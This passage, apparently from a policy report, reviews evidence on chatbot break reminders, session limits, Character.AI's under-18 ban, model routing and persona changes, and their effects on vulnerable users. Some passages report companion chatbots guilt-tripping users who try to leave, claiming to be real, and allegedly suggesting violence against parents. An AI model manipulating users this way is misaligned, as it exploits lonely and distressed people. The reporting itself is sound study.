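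Gambling operators have also tried forcing players to take breaks. *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, by Auer and colleagues, reports an early test involving 7,190 Norwegians whose gambling terminals shut them out for 90 seconds after an hour of play. The break made no significant difference to how much they staked or how long they played in the next session, and they spent more over the following 24 hours. However, they were compared with people who had stopped by themselves just before the hour was up and who may have been less intense gamblers, so the higher spending may not have been a reaction to the break.

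A randomised experiment avoided this problem. *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023) analysed 23,234 customers of Norsk Tipping, Norway's national gambling operator. After about an hour of online gambling, players saw a pop-up with a countdown and were randomly assigned a break of 90 seconds, 5 minutes or 15 minutes. About 60% were in a control group that got the operator's usual 90-second break, because the operator worried about annoying its customers. The other groups also got a logout button.

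Players with longer breaks tended to stay away longer after the countdown ended, and they interacted more often with the pop-up, for instance by logging out. An earlier analysis of the experiment, *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, found that the 15-minute break led to disproportionately longer voluntary pauses than the shorter breaks did. The 15-minute break did not lead players to bet more when they came back. After about five weeks, everyone went back to the 90-second break. Most of the gains then faded, and those that lasted were mainly among people who had received many long breaks.

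A chatbot's reminder is weaker than any of these breaks, since the user can dismiss it in a second. Chatbots could easily copy the logout button, which ChatGPT's sample pop-up lacks. The comparison with gambling is limited, however. A slot machine takes the player's money with each spin, so stopping has an immediate benefit. A chatbot conversation may be helping the user, who may also feel rude or abandoned if they leave halfway through.

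### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

TikTok's audience is closer to that of chatbots, though people use the app differently. It sets a default limit of 60 minutes a day for teenagers, who can continue by entering a passcode. In October 2024, NPR reported on internal documents that became public in a lawsuit by Kentucky's attorney general. The documents suggest that the limit hardly changed teenagers' behaviour. Their average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. TikTok objected that the complaint quoted selectively and took outdated documents out of context.

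A small average change could still include a useful effect on a few teenagers. But entering the passcode takes more effort than tapping ChatGPT's "Keep chatting" button, and the result gives no reason to expect a one-tap reminder to cut use by much.

No published trial of break reminders with chatbot users appears to exist, but researchers have run field experiments on how much people use chatbots. In one, *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), giving a chatbot a "relational" persona increased users' total session time by about 11%. The platforms and users are different, so one can't subtract one percentage from the other, but a provider that adds a reminder while making its chatbot warmer and more personal may well end up with longer sessions than before.

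### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Messages telling users that they are talking to a machine have a different purpose from break reminders, because they target a belief or an attachment rather than the time spent. Products often combine the two. Copilot's pop-up reads "Copilot is an AI, but you’re not" before suggesting a break, and California requires a combined notice for minors, as described in Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

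Public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued against routine reminders of this kind in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* identifies their article as an opinion paper. The paper draws on earlier research but does not test any reminder.

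They first argue that the reminder tells users what they already know. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots know their companion is not human and become strongly attached anyway. Knowing this may even encourage attachment, because people confide in a chatbot when they expect that a machine won't judge them or gossip about them, and confiding tends to increase closeness. Campos-Castillo explained this reasoning in an interview with Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*.

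Their second argument is that the reminder can harm users. Some users get comfort from a chatbot and are also sad that it is not a person, which researchers have called a "bittersweet paradox". Telling an isolated user that their one source of support isn't human may leave them feeling more alone. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that, in the most extreme case, a user may want to leave this reality to join the chatbot in its own. They point to a young person who expressed this wish in a final message before dying by suicide. The message shows that someone in crisis can have this idea, but not that a reminder caused it or would make it more common.

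In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, argues for reminders on the grounds that people can know they are using an AI and still start to treat it as a human with emotions. He says an interruption disturbs this process before an attachment forms. If he is right, reminders might work better in the first few weeks, so studies of people who are already attached don't settle whether reminders work.

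Honesty is another reason for these reminders. Common Sense Media found that Character.AI's companions may claim to be real despite the app's disclaimers. When a character says that, the user deserves a correction from outside the role-play, whether or not it reduces attachment. A user with psychosis who believes a chatbot is conscious may also need a correction, though a single line of text is unlikely to shift a delusion. A blog post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute questions whether short warnings can protect even ordinary users, given how readily people see minds in things that talk.

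Much of the disagreement is about timing. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts and may do less harm when the conversation is not emotional. They want research on when to send reminders and when to pause them. Until then, it seems sensible to correct a false claim when a character makes it, to answer honestly when a user asks, and to avoid sending a timed reminder while a user is describing their loneliness. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a less intrusive alternative, in which cues in the product consistently identify ChatGPT as AI and the model avoids implying that it has feelings.

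### How to test a reminder

A provider could test fairly cheaply whether break reminders work by running a micro-randomised trial. This kind of trial randomises each eligible moment, instead of assigning each person once to a treatment or control group, so the same person gets a prompt on some occasions and none on others. Researchers developed the method for phone apps that send health prompts, whose effect may depend on the time of day or wear off with repetition.

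The first step is to define the decision point, the moment when the system might send a reminder. This could be each time a user reaches 60 minutes in a session, with a session ending after 30 minutes of inactivity. The persona experiment defined its sessions this way, then repeated its analysis with inactivity cut-offs of 60 and 90 minutes to check that the results did not depend on the choice. Moments when the user has an active crisis flag should not be eligible, because those users need the response that the flag calls for, and whether they get it should not depend on chance.

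At each eligible moment, the system randomly either shows a reminder or doesn't, say with equal probability. A blank pop-up would be a useful third option. The gambling trial in *Impact of Warning Pop-Up Messages on the Gambling Behavior, Craving, and Cognitions* used one as a control, which lets researchers separate the effect of the words from the effect of the interruption. A fourth option could add to the reminder a statement that the chatbot is not human, so that researchers could tell which part of a combined notice like Copilot's had an effect.

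The near-term outcome should be something that the reminder could plausibly change within minutes, for example whether the user stops within ten minutes and stays away for at least half an hour. The basic estimate is then:

effect = share who stop after a reminder − share who stop without one

Suppose users stop 27% of the time with a reminder and 25% of the time without one, a difference of two percentage points. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial would need roughly 7,700 eligible moments in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. In practice it would need more, because several moments from the same person are not independent. A large provider could still collect them quickly. The provider should also record total use over the next 24 hours, in case people make up the lost time later, and compare the effect of the first reminder a person sees with that of the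 tenth.

Later outcomes matter more and are harder to measure. The provider could survey users after eight weeks about outcomes such as sleep, loneliness and emotional reliance. By then every user would have received reminders at some moments and not at others, so the moment-by-moment assignment can't show the effect of the whole programme. To measure that, the provider would also have to randomly assign some users to get no reminders throughout and compare them with the rest.

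Even with this design, it would be hard to detect an effect on the most serious harms. If 0.15% of users in the group without reminders showed explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week, the trial would need about a million people in each group to detect a 10% relative reduction. ChatGPT has enough users for that, but most companion apps do not. The trial would also rely on a classifier to count worrying messages, and the count could fall simply because people were writing to the chatbot less.

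## Session limits and enforced time away

Session limits can cap the minutes per day, close the chatbot at certain hours or remove a feature. They can limit use by people who dismiss every reminder, but they can also take away the only support some of those people have.

### Who sets the limit

Some of the best evidence on self-imposed limits comes from research on phone use. *Digital Addiction* (2022), by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, reports a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Some participants received a tool that let them cap their daily time on particular apps, with each cap taking effect the next day. Over 12 weeks they spent about 16% less time on social media and other tempting apps, although nobody paid them to set a cap.

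The overnight delay probably helps, because a person who decides at noon how late to stay up cannot easily undo that decision at midnight. A limit that the user can cancel at once is weaker. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* describes an analysis of 334 Reddit posts by people who felt addicted to chatbots or feared they might be. One poster repeatedly deleted the app and downloaded it again.

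ChatGPT's parental controls let parents set limits for a child who would not choose one. Parents may know things that a provider usually doesn't, such as that the child has an exam tomorrow or has stopped seeing friends. But many parents don't know that their children use chatbots at all, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said in KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids in Wake of Chatbot*. TechRadar reported that Character.AI planned controls that would show parents how much time a teenager spent on the app and with which characters. These controls would not limit the teenager's use.

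A parent's limit can also cause a conflict that involves the chatbot. Two Texas families allege in a lawsuit that a Character.AI chatbot told a young user that killing his parents could be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*).

Limits set by the provider apply to everyone in a group, such as all users under 18. The provider can impose them without flagging individual users, but it must know who belongs to the group, and it knows little about what each person will lose because of them.

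### Character.AI's limits for under-18s

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. In the meantime, it limited them to two hours of chat a day at first and said it would lower this cap over the following weeks. The ban affected about 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

The company said it was responding to reports and regulators' questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Better filters would not remove that concern, which is a reason to limit open-ended chat itself.

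The first cap, of two hours a day, probably made little difference to many users, since the company's chief executive had put average use at 80 minutes a day. But *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of Character.AI, mentions reports of teenagers using it for up to seven hours a day. A teenager who used it that much would have lost five hours on the first day and all open-ended chat within four weeks.

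Under-18s could still generate images and view old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. Character.AI also said it was working on ways for them to make videos and stories with its characters, as Nolan reported. The company consulted teenagers through the non-profit ConnectSafely, gave users time to download their conversations and apologised to them by letter. It also worked with two support services, Koko and ThroughLine, to direct users at risk to help outside the app, as Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* reported.

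Critics agreed with the ban's aim but thought it was being introduced too quickly. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the ban but told KQED that some teenagers might feel as if their best friend had died. She asked the state to warn parents to watch for changes in the weeks afterwards. Torney wanted a slower wind-down and more active help connecting distressed teenagers with clinicians. The California Department of Public Health's *State Highlights Mental Health Resources for California Youth* (2025), issued the day before the cut-off, listed sources of support and said experts were still assessing the possible effects on mental health.

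Users' posts give some idea of how such restrictions feel. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. One user said an app had helped them manage their mental health until an age restriction shut them out. Some posters supported sensible limits and a ban on sexual material but objected to losing emotional support and creative role-play as well. Others described harm from using the apps, including one who was giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people.

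These posts come from people who chose to write about their experience, and the researchers could not verify anyone's age. The posts show that a limit can remove something a teenager relies on, but not how often this happens. They also do not show how many of the teenagers who lost access in November 2025 slept better, became more distressed or moved to another chatbot.

Some teenagers may have kept their access by giving a false age. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* describes Character.AI's age enforcement as weak and reports anecdotally that young people still get in. The company announced a new age-checking system along with the ban, but stricter checks can drive users away. One poster in the Reddit study stopped using a platform because it asked them to verify their face.

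China has tried limits on a much larger scale, for online games. In 2019 its government restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of play on most days and banned play at night. In 2021 it tightened the limit to one hour a day, only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. David Zendle and colleagues examined the 2019 rules in a 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, using records of more than 7 billion hours of play. They found no credible evidence that heavy gaming became less common. Their data did not identify players' ages, so they could have missed a fall among minors, and the study did not cover the stricter 2021 rules. Still, even a legal limit that a national government imposes on a whole industry does not guarantee less use.

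### Two weeks without AI assistants

A randomised trial offers more direct evidence on time away from chatbots, though only from adults who agreed to it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They invited 1,250 and enrolled 625. Participants had to use ChatGPT as their main AI assistant for at least 15 minutes a day, have used it for at least a month, use Chrome as their main browser, and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week.

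The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day as a control. They balanced the groups by how heavily and how long people had used ChatGPT. They had both groups abstain to discourage people from dropping out or giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services. It also checked each participant's list of ChatGPT conversations, so it could detect messages sent from a phone. To track use of other assistants on phones, the researchers had to rely on participants' reports.

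Among those who completed the final survey, 81.4% of the two-week group and 91.6% of the control group complied fully. A larger share of the control group dropped out (25.7%, compared with 14.1%), perhaps because their bonus for complying was only $5.71 for one day, compared with $80 for two weeks. Uneven dropout can bias a trial, but an analysis that adjusted for it gave similar results.

The table gives the main differences between the two groups, measured in standard deviations (the typical spread of scores between people).

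| Outcome | Two-week group compared with control | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social life | +0.14 | No |
| Time spent socialising | +0.13 | No, but the gap widened over the two weeks |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.16 | Yes |

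The effect on loneliness is small. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.10 means the average person in the two-week group was less lonely than about 54% of the control group, where 50% would mean no difference. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on mood or broader psychological wellbeing. They had designed the trial to detect effects of at least 0.3, so it could easily have missed smaller ones.

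Participants described an improvement in their social lives in 41.5% of answers, little or no change in 42.3%, and a worse or mixed experience in 8.8%. In 7.7% of answers, they said they had turned to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, for instance by asking relatives for recipes. People who had used ChatGPT for longer gained more, but those who used it for more hours a day did not.

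Two weeks after the trial ended, 442 participants answered a follow-up survey, and the former abstainers were still less lonely. They also said they were using AI less than the control group. However, the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference in use, so the lasting benefit may not have come from lower use.

### Why the trial says little about people in distress

The participants had agreed in advance to stop, knew when they would regain access and were paid to wait. Anyone unwilling to give up their chatbot for $40 a week was ineligible. A person whose provider suddenly locks them out has not agreed to this and may experience the limit as a punishment or rejection.

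They also used AI mainly for practical tasks. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, and only 3.2% of the conversation topics the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. A chatbot is harder to replace for someone who talks to it because they have no one else than for someone who uses it for recipes and could ask a sister instead.

The trial was also far too small to detect rare harm. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, so a group of 306 would be expected to include fewer than one such person. The trial could have missed a severe reaction in one user out of a thousand even as users became slightly less lonely on average.

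Finally, the trial blocked many AI services at once, while a provider can usually limit only its own. A user who reaches a cap on one companion app can open another, which may handle a crisis worse. Zhao and colleagues think complete abstention is unlikely to be practical or desirable, given the benefits of AI, and would prefer assistants that encourage contact with other people.

### What a limit should measure

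*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up of companion app users. It surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI and reached 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. People who had used the app intensively at the start tended to do so later, and they also used it more for companionship and disclosed more about themselves.

This continued use was associated with slightly lower wellbeing. Heavier users at follow-up spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The association through in-person contact was small, with each additional standard deviation of chatbot use linked to wellbeing only about 0.02 standard deviations lower.

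The survey cannot show that Character.AI caused the difference. Zhang and colleagues measured in-person contact only at follow-up, at the same time as chatbot use and wellbeing, so people may have turned to the app because they were already isolated. Also, 62.9% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they were no longer active on Prolific. The most intensive users were less likely to return, and they are the people a limit would affect most. Statistical corrections can reduce this problem but not remove it.

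Both studies fit the idea that chatbots can displace human company. If harm arises that way, a limit would help only users who spent some of the freed time with other people or on something else they needed, such as sleep. A user who lives alone might spend the time after an evening cap alone with nothing to do.

Capping session length may also miss people who are becoming dependent. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Self-reported dependence was correlated with how often people used a chatbot (0.53, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and with how much their use had changed (0.35). Session length did not distinguish dependent users from the rest. The typical dependent user opened a chatbot several times a day and said their use had "increased a lot", while others typically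 used one several times a week and reported a small increase.

Someone who opens ChatGPT for five minutes twenty times a day would never trigger a one-hour session limit. A daily total would count those visits, and comparing it with the user's past totals would show whether 20 minutes a day had become two hours. That comparison could reveal the kind of gradual decline that Morrin and colleagues describe. But use can also rise sharply because someone has started a new job or is writing a thesis, so a sharp increase is a better reason for a check-in than for an automatic lockout.

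The results are tentative because participants judged their own dependence and recalled their own use. Only five of the 74 who felt dependent reported companionship-related reasons for using a chatbot, and session length may matter more on companion apps. Milton and colleagues say their findings do not justify immediate policy changes, but they suggest that lawmakers consider how often people use chatbots as well as how long each session lasts.

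### Apps that discourage leaving

Some products make it harder for people to stop using them. UBC reports that users who try to delete a Character.AI account see a pop-up that reads, "You’ll lose everything…the love we shared…and the memories we have together". The company has also sent users emails from new characters to draw them back, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*.

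The characters themselves can do the same in conversation. One poster in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues said that a character acted upset whenever they told it they would be away for a while. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew it was not real.

In the 2025 study *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined how six popular companion apps replied when users said goodbye. Around 40% of the replies used tactics such as guilt or hints about what the user would miss. In experiments, such replies kept people chatting after they had said goodbye.

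A provider that uses these tactics and then imposes a time limit is restricting behaviour it has encouraged. Removing the tactics is a less intrusive first step, since it takes nothing from the user and requires no judgement about who is at risk. It also makes any limit easier to accept. If a character pleads with a lonely user to stay and the app then closes, the user may feel they have abandoned someone.

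### When a limit interrupts a crisis

The most serious objection to session limits is that they may cut off a user who is disclosing suicidal thoughts. A teenager with a two-hour limit might spend most of it on role-play, then write ten minutes before it runs out that they would rather not wake up tomorrow. If the chat closes on schedule, the teenager loses support when they most need it and may be discouraged from telling anyone else.

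Losing access may itself be dangerous for some people. Halpern pointed to an association between abrupt loss and some suicidal behaviour. KQED describes a 14-year-old boy in Florida who became despondent after his mother took away his phone. She later interpreted his reaction as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. He died by suicide, but Nolan reports that he had been talking to a Character.AI chatbot minutes before his death, so the effect of losing access cannot be separated from the effect of the conversations. Namvarpour and colleagues also quote a user who had a panic attack on waking to find a site unavailable. Because an outage comes without warning, a sudden lockout might affect that user similarly.

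A warning is the simplest safeguard. The app could warn the user 15 minutes and again 5 minutes before the limit, so that they don't begin a painful subject without knowing how much time is left. The notice should come from the app rather than the character and state when access will return.

The chatbot can also wind the conversation down. In the last few minutes, it could stop introducing new topics or plot twists, ask what the user plans to do next, and help them choose someone to contact if they are upset. Saving the chat would let them continue later without repeating everything. If the user is losing access permanently, the wind-down can be spread over weeks. Character.AI did this by gradually lowering its daily cap, but all its under-18 users faced the same deadline, so it is impossible to tell from the rollout whether Torney's slower version would have been safer.

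Session limits need an exemption for users in immediate danger. If a message is flagged as a possible sign of crisis, the countdown should stop until the chatbot has asked about suicidal thoughts and offered a crisis referral. The provider can reasonably apply this exemption on fairly weak evidence, because a false alarm only gives a safe user a little more time, while a missed crisis could leave someone alone when they are in danger.

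An exemption does little good, and could increase the danger, if the chatbot handles crises badly, as the companion apps did in the tests by Liao and colleagues. The exempt conversation should therefore continue in a separate support mode that has no role-play and that the provider has tested for handling crises. This would also give users less reason to mention suicide just to get more time with a favourite character.

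An exemption from the session limit for users in crisis depends on the system recognising the crisis, and the people at highest risk may say very little. A provider could reduce this dependence by keeping a basic support chat and helpline details available to everyone after the limit. A user who had disclosed nothing during the session could then still ask for help after losing access to the character.

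The exemption should not cover every kind of distress. A user who has been awake for two nights and feels invincible may need the conversation to end so that they can sleep. Unless they also show signs of immediate danger, a short wind-down with clear advice to rest and contact someone they trust makes more sense than unlimited extra time.

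## Switching the model or changing the persona

A support mode with no role-play keeps the conversation open, but the user may feel that a stranger has taken over. Providers can make other changes that leave most of the service in place, such as sending a message to a different model, making the persona less intimate, ending a role-play, switching off the chatbot's memory or withdrawing a character.

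In their study of teenagers' Reddit posts, Namvarpour and colleagues argue that a chatbot relationship depends on replies that respond to the user, a past the two seem to share, and the user's sense of talking to someone in particular. By that account, a new model or a cooler tone might change the replies, switching off memory might remove the shared past, and withdrawing a character might remove the sense of talking to someone in particular.

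### What the user notices

With model routing, the user may notice only a change in tone. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in September 2025 that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (reproduced in Willison, 2025), so users who didn't ask had to guess from the tone.

When a provider makes a persona less intimate, the companion may stop flirting or decline a romantic scene it would once have joined. Character.AI made this change for teenagers. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan et al., 2026) examined five cases in which a provider narrowed what users could say or role-play, including Character.AI's change and ChatGPT's routing. The provider did not adequately explain the change beforehand in any of the five.

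The end of a role-play is more obvious to users than a change of model. After Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023 without alerting users, companions that had accepted their advances replied "let's change the subject".

A user whose chatbot has lost its memory has to explain again who their sister is or what happened last week. In a related change, the companion app Chai limited visible chat history to the last 14 days. Users objected, saying that they went back to resume older conversations. Do and colleagues studied seven limits on the amount or persistence of interaction, and providers gave adequate notice of three of them.

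When a provider withdraws a character, users can no longer talk to it, although the rest of the app may still work. Character.AI removed some characters because of copyright claims. The study covered 11 withdrawals, most of which closed a whole service. Providers adequately announced five of the 11.

### How OpenAI routed sensitive conversations

GPT-5 launched in August 2025 as a group of models, with a router that switched ChatGPT to deeper reasoning when a question needed it, as Fortune (2025) described. That September, OpenAI also made the router a safety measure by extending it to conversations involving acute distress. OpenAI argued that reasoning models spend longer on the context before they answer, and said its tests showed that they follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate into breaking them.

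The system chose a model for each message. If a user wrote about a bereavement, it could send that message to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such topics. If the next message was about dinner, the user's usual model could answer it, so the style of the replies might change within one conversation.

The trigger for switching models also seemed to widen. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had first spoken of acute distress, whereas Turley spoke of "sensitive and emotional topics". According to heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics*, it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be.

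Many paying subscribers were furious, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. In a later Q&A with OpenAI, which drew more than 1,200 comments, users said they had chosen GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 but received replies marked as retried with another model. The Decoder reported that the triggers often seemed minor, such as venting. These complaints do not show how often the router switched models unnecessarily, because people who liked a routed reply, or never noticed one, had little reason to comment.

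No published measurement appears to show whether routing itself helped. The evidence OpenAI gave was about reasoning models in general. The improvements OpenAI reported in May 2026 came from new training and from safety summaries, and its account of them does not mention routing.

OpenAI seems to have since abandoned routing in its original form. According to Gizmodo, the company made its cheapest model the default for free users to save money. At the same time, it stopped sending sensitive messages to a reasoning model, partly because it considered GPT-5.2 Instant better able to handle them. It is less clear what happened for paying users. If the default model can respond safely, the provider can avoid a switch that may upset users.

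### Replika and GPT-4o

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide. Users on Reddit reacted so strongly that moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, the company allowed people who had joined before February to switch back to the earlier version.

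De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, used software to rate the mood of 12,793 posts on Replika forums from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 afterwards, and positive posts from 24 to 60. Because people were posting much more overall, the share of negative posts is a better guide, and it rose by 11 percentage points. That share fell by about one point over the same weeks of 2022, and by about four after a different Replika update.

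These comparisons make it unlikely that the season, or irritation with updates in general, explains the reaction. They do not show how many users became ill, because forum posts record only the mood of people who post. The loss of sexual content may not have been the only cause. Users without a subscription never had that feature, but they also seem to have been affected, since people complained that their companions' personalities had changed. De Freitas and colleagues call this "identity discontinuity", meaning that the companion no longer seems to be the same individual.

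In one survey, 120 Replika users imagined losing various things for good. On a 100-point scale of mourning, they gave their Replika 64, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47. The survey recruited people through Replika's online communities, so it probably reached unusually attached users.

GPT-4o was part of a general-purpose chatbot, but its withdrawal caused a similar protest. OpenAI removed it when GPT-5 launched in August 2025. Within days the company said that paying Plus subscribers could keep using it, as ACS reported. An analysis of the "#Keep4o" campaign, which Do and colleagues summarise, found that people had relied on the model for practical work, felt attached to it as an irreplaceable companion, and cared about having a choice.

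Teenagers describe similar reactions in the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed. They repeatedly mention platform changes and interruptions, and knowing that a companion was artificial did not prevent grief or distress. Namvarpour and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that an update or a forgotten detail can feel like a rupture in a relationship. When Character.AI introduced its PipSqueak 2 model, for example, users complained that characters had become repetitive and no longer matched their earlier personalities. But some of the teenagers describe characters that drifted into unwanted romantic or sexual roles, and a less intimate persona could be a relief to them.

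### Thirty disruptions compared

*Disrupted Companionship* is the broadest comparison of such changes. Do and colleagues searched for changes to companion apps and general-purpose chatbots with at least a million downloads, then ran a second search for services that had closed. They found 30 events on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026 and sorted them into six types. They also judged whether each event caused "relational discontinuity", meaning that it removed or substantially restricted something users relied on to continue the relationship.

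| Type of change | Events | Events with high relational discontinuity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of a service, model or character | 11 | 11 | Closure of the companion app Soulmate |
| Limit on the amount or persistence of interaction | 7 | 4 | Chai's 14-day chat history |
| Limit on what users can discuss or role-play | 5 | 5 | ChatGPT's safety routing |
| Change of the underlying model | 4 | 1 | Character.AI's PipSqueak 2 |
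| Loss of one way to reach the chatbot | 2 | 0 | Removal of SpicyChat's iPhone app |
| Removal of a feature | 1 | 1 | Replika's erotic role-play |

Half of the events happened for safety or regulatory reasons, including all five limits on what users could discuss. A provider can therefore cause this kind of loss while trying to protect people.

To measure reactions, Do and colleagues studied the 19 events that had a clear date and enough discussion on Reddit. They collected about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums devoted to the products, covering the 90 days before each change and the 14 days after it. They used software to estimate how many showed signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and to score language associated with grief.

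The comparison method is an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier pattern forward and looks for a break when the change occurs. In simplified form:

expected level on a given day = usual level + earlier trend + movement in control forums + jump at the change + change in trend afterwards

The control forums were about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. They help separate a reaction to the chatbot from the effects of, say, a news event that made everyone on Reddit more anxious. The statistical model estimates the effects of all 19 events together, so the estimates for events with little data also draw on data from the others.

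The table shows the immediate changes that passed the researchers' statistical test. The last two columns compare events with and without a particular risk factor. Transition support means practical help such as a chat export, continued access to the old model, a refund or mental health resources.

| Sign in posts | Rise in odds after an average event | Extra rise with high relational discontinuity | Extra rise without transition support |
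|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 10.1% | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Stress | 5.8% | 12.3% | No clear effect |
| Suicidal expression | 11.5% | 45.6% | No clear effect |
| Loneliness | No clear effect | 35.2% | 49.2% |
| Depression | No clear effect | 9.7% | 7.7% |

An 11.5% rise in the odds of suicidal expression can sound larger than it is. If 2% of posts had contained such expression before the change (an invented figure), the rise would bring that to about 2.2%. The estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from roughly a 1% fall to a 25% rise. Emotional intensity in grief-related language increased too, while stress tended to subside over the following days.

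Some results are hard to interpret. Changes with high relational discontinuity were followed by more positive grief-related language, but also by more loneliness and suicidal expression. Poor communication had no clear immediate effect, but the later trend in depression was worse. The software was also trained to recognise suicidal expression partly on posts from a forum for suicidal people, so it may have misread posts saying that an update had "killed" a companion.

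Do and colleagues pool the events and publish no separate results for Replika, Character.AI, ChatGPT or any other platform, so readers can't tell from the figures how people reacted to ChatGPT's routing or which company handled its changes best. They also included most events only if users had visibly objected, so the average event in the study is probably more upsetting than the average update.

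### A whole product and one flagged user

Nearly all of this evidence concerns changes to a whole product, whereas a provider that responds to a flag changes the chatbot for one person, perhaps for a single message. That person is more likely than the average user to be in danger, so both the benefit of a safer reply and the harm of an apparent rejection could be greater.

When Replika changed for everyone, users could compare experiences and blame the company, but someone whose companion alone turns cold may think they have done something wrong. In *“Death” of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) analysed about 800 Reddit posts and found that some people interpreted an ambiguous change as the companion deciding to break up with them. Others complained that their companion kept slipping out of character and felt that the standard model had taken over, an impression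 that routing could easily produce.

The product-wide cases show that a change in a chatbot's behaviour can hurt people even when they can still use the chatbot, which is a good reason to explain a switch and keep it as small as possible. These cases cannot show how often a targeted switch upsets someone, or whether it prevents more harm than it causes. Forum studies are poorly suited to answering those questions because individual accounts are switched on different days, so there is no common date around which to look for a sudden change in what people post.

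A provider could test the effect of changing the persona without withholding protection from anyone. Every flagged user would get a reply from the safer model, but the provider would randomly assign each user either the persona's familiar voice or a plain voice with a one-line explanation. It could then compare how many people in each group continued talking, answered a question about their safety or used a helpline link.

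### When the harmful persona is the one the user needs

The persona that encourages the most dependence may also be the most painful to lose. In the posts that Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied, users who expressed intense grief also tended to describe the companion in strongly human terms, with a personal name and the language of love or family. De Freitas and colleagues found that Replika users in romantic relationships with their companions felt closer to them than users whose companions were friends.

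*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), a largely speculative analysis, lists two traits that together make this worse: relationships with AI companions have no natural endpoint, but they can end if the company discontinues the product. Waiting is also risky, because the attachment may deepen and make a later loss more painful. Meanwhile, the user remains exposed to the persona's weaknesses, which in tests by Liao and colleagues included handling a crisis.

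The provider can often change the harmful behaviour and leave the rest of the persona alone. A character can stop pleading with users to stay, or agreeing that life is hopeless, without losing its name, sense of humour or knowledge of the user's family. Do and colleagues also recommend preserving the features that support a relationship unless the necessary change directly affects those features.

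Keeping the same persona doesn't work if the relationship itself is the danger. A sexual role-play with a minor has to end, and a familiar voice may strengthen the delusion of someone who believes the character is sending them secret messages. If a persona is encouraging suicide, the provider should stop the persona immediately, even if this may upset the user. The replacement should stay in the conversation so that the user doesn't lose the companion and the support at the same time.

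### Notice, gradual change, memory and choice

Advance notice has some experimental support. Do and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a warning before the end of an immersive AI interaction reduced people's feelings of loss, especially among those who were more attached. But notice may not be enough for an established relationship. Soulmate announced its closure about a week ahead and offered no other support, and users still held digital funerals.

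In a crisis there is no time to warn users before switching models, so the app has to explain the switch as it happens. It could show a short message saying that a different model is answering for now and that the user has done nothing wrong. The message should also say whether the usual companion will return. Users would get more information than they did from ChatGPT when it routed them to another model, though nobody seems to have tested whether such a message would reassure them or make them feel watched.

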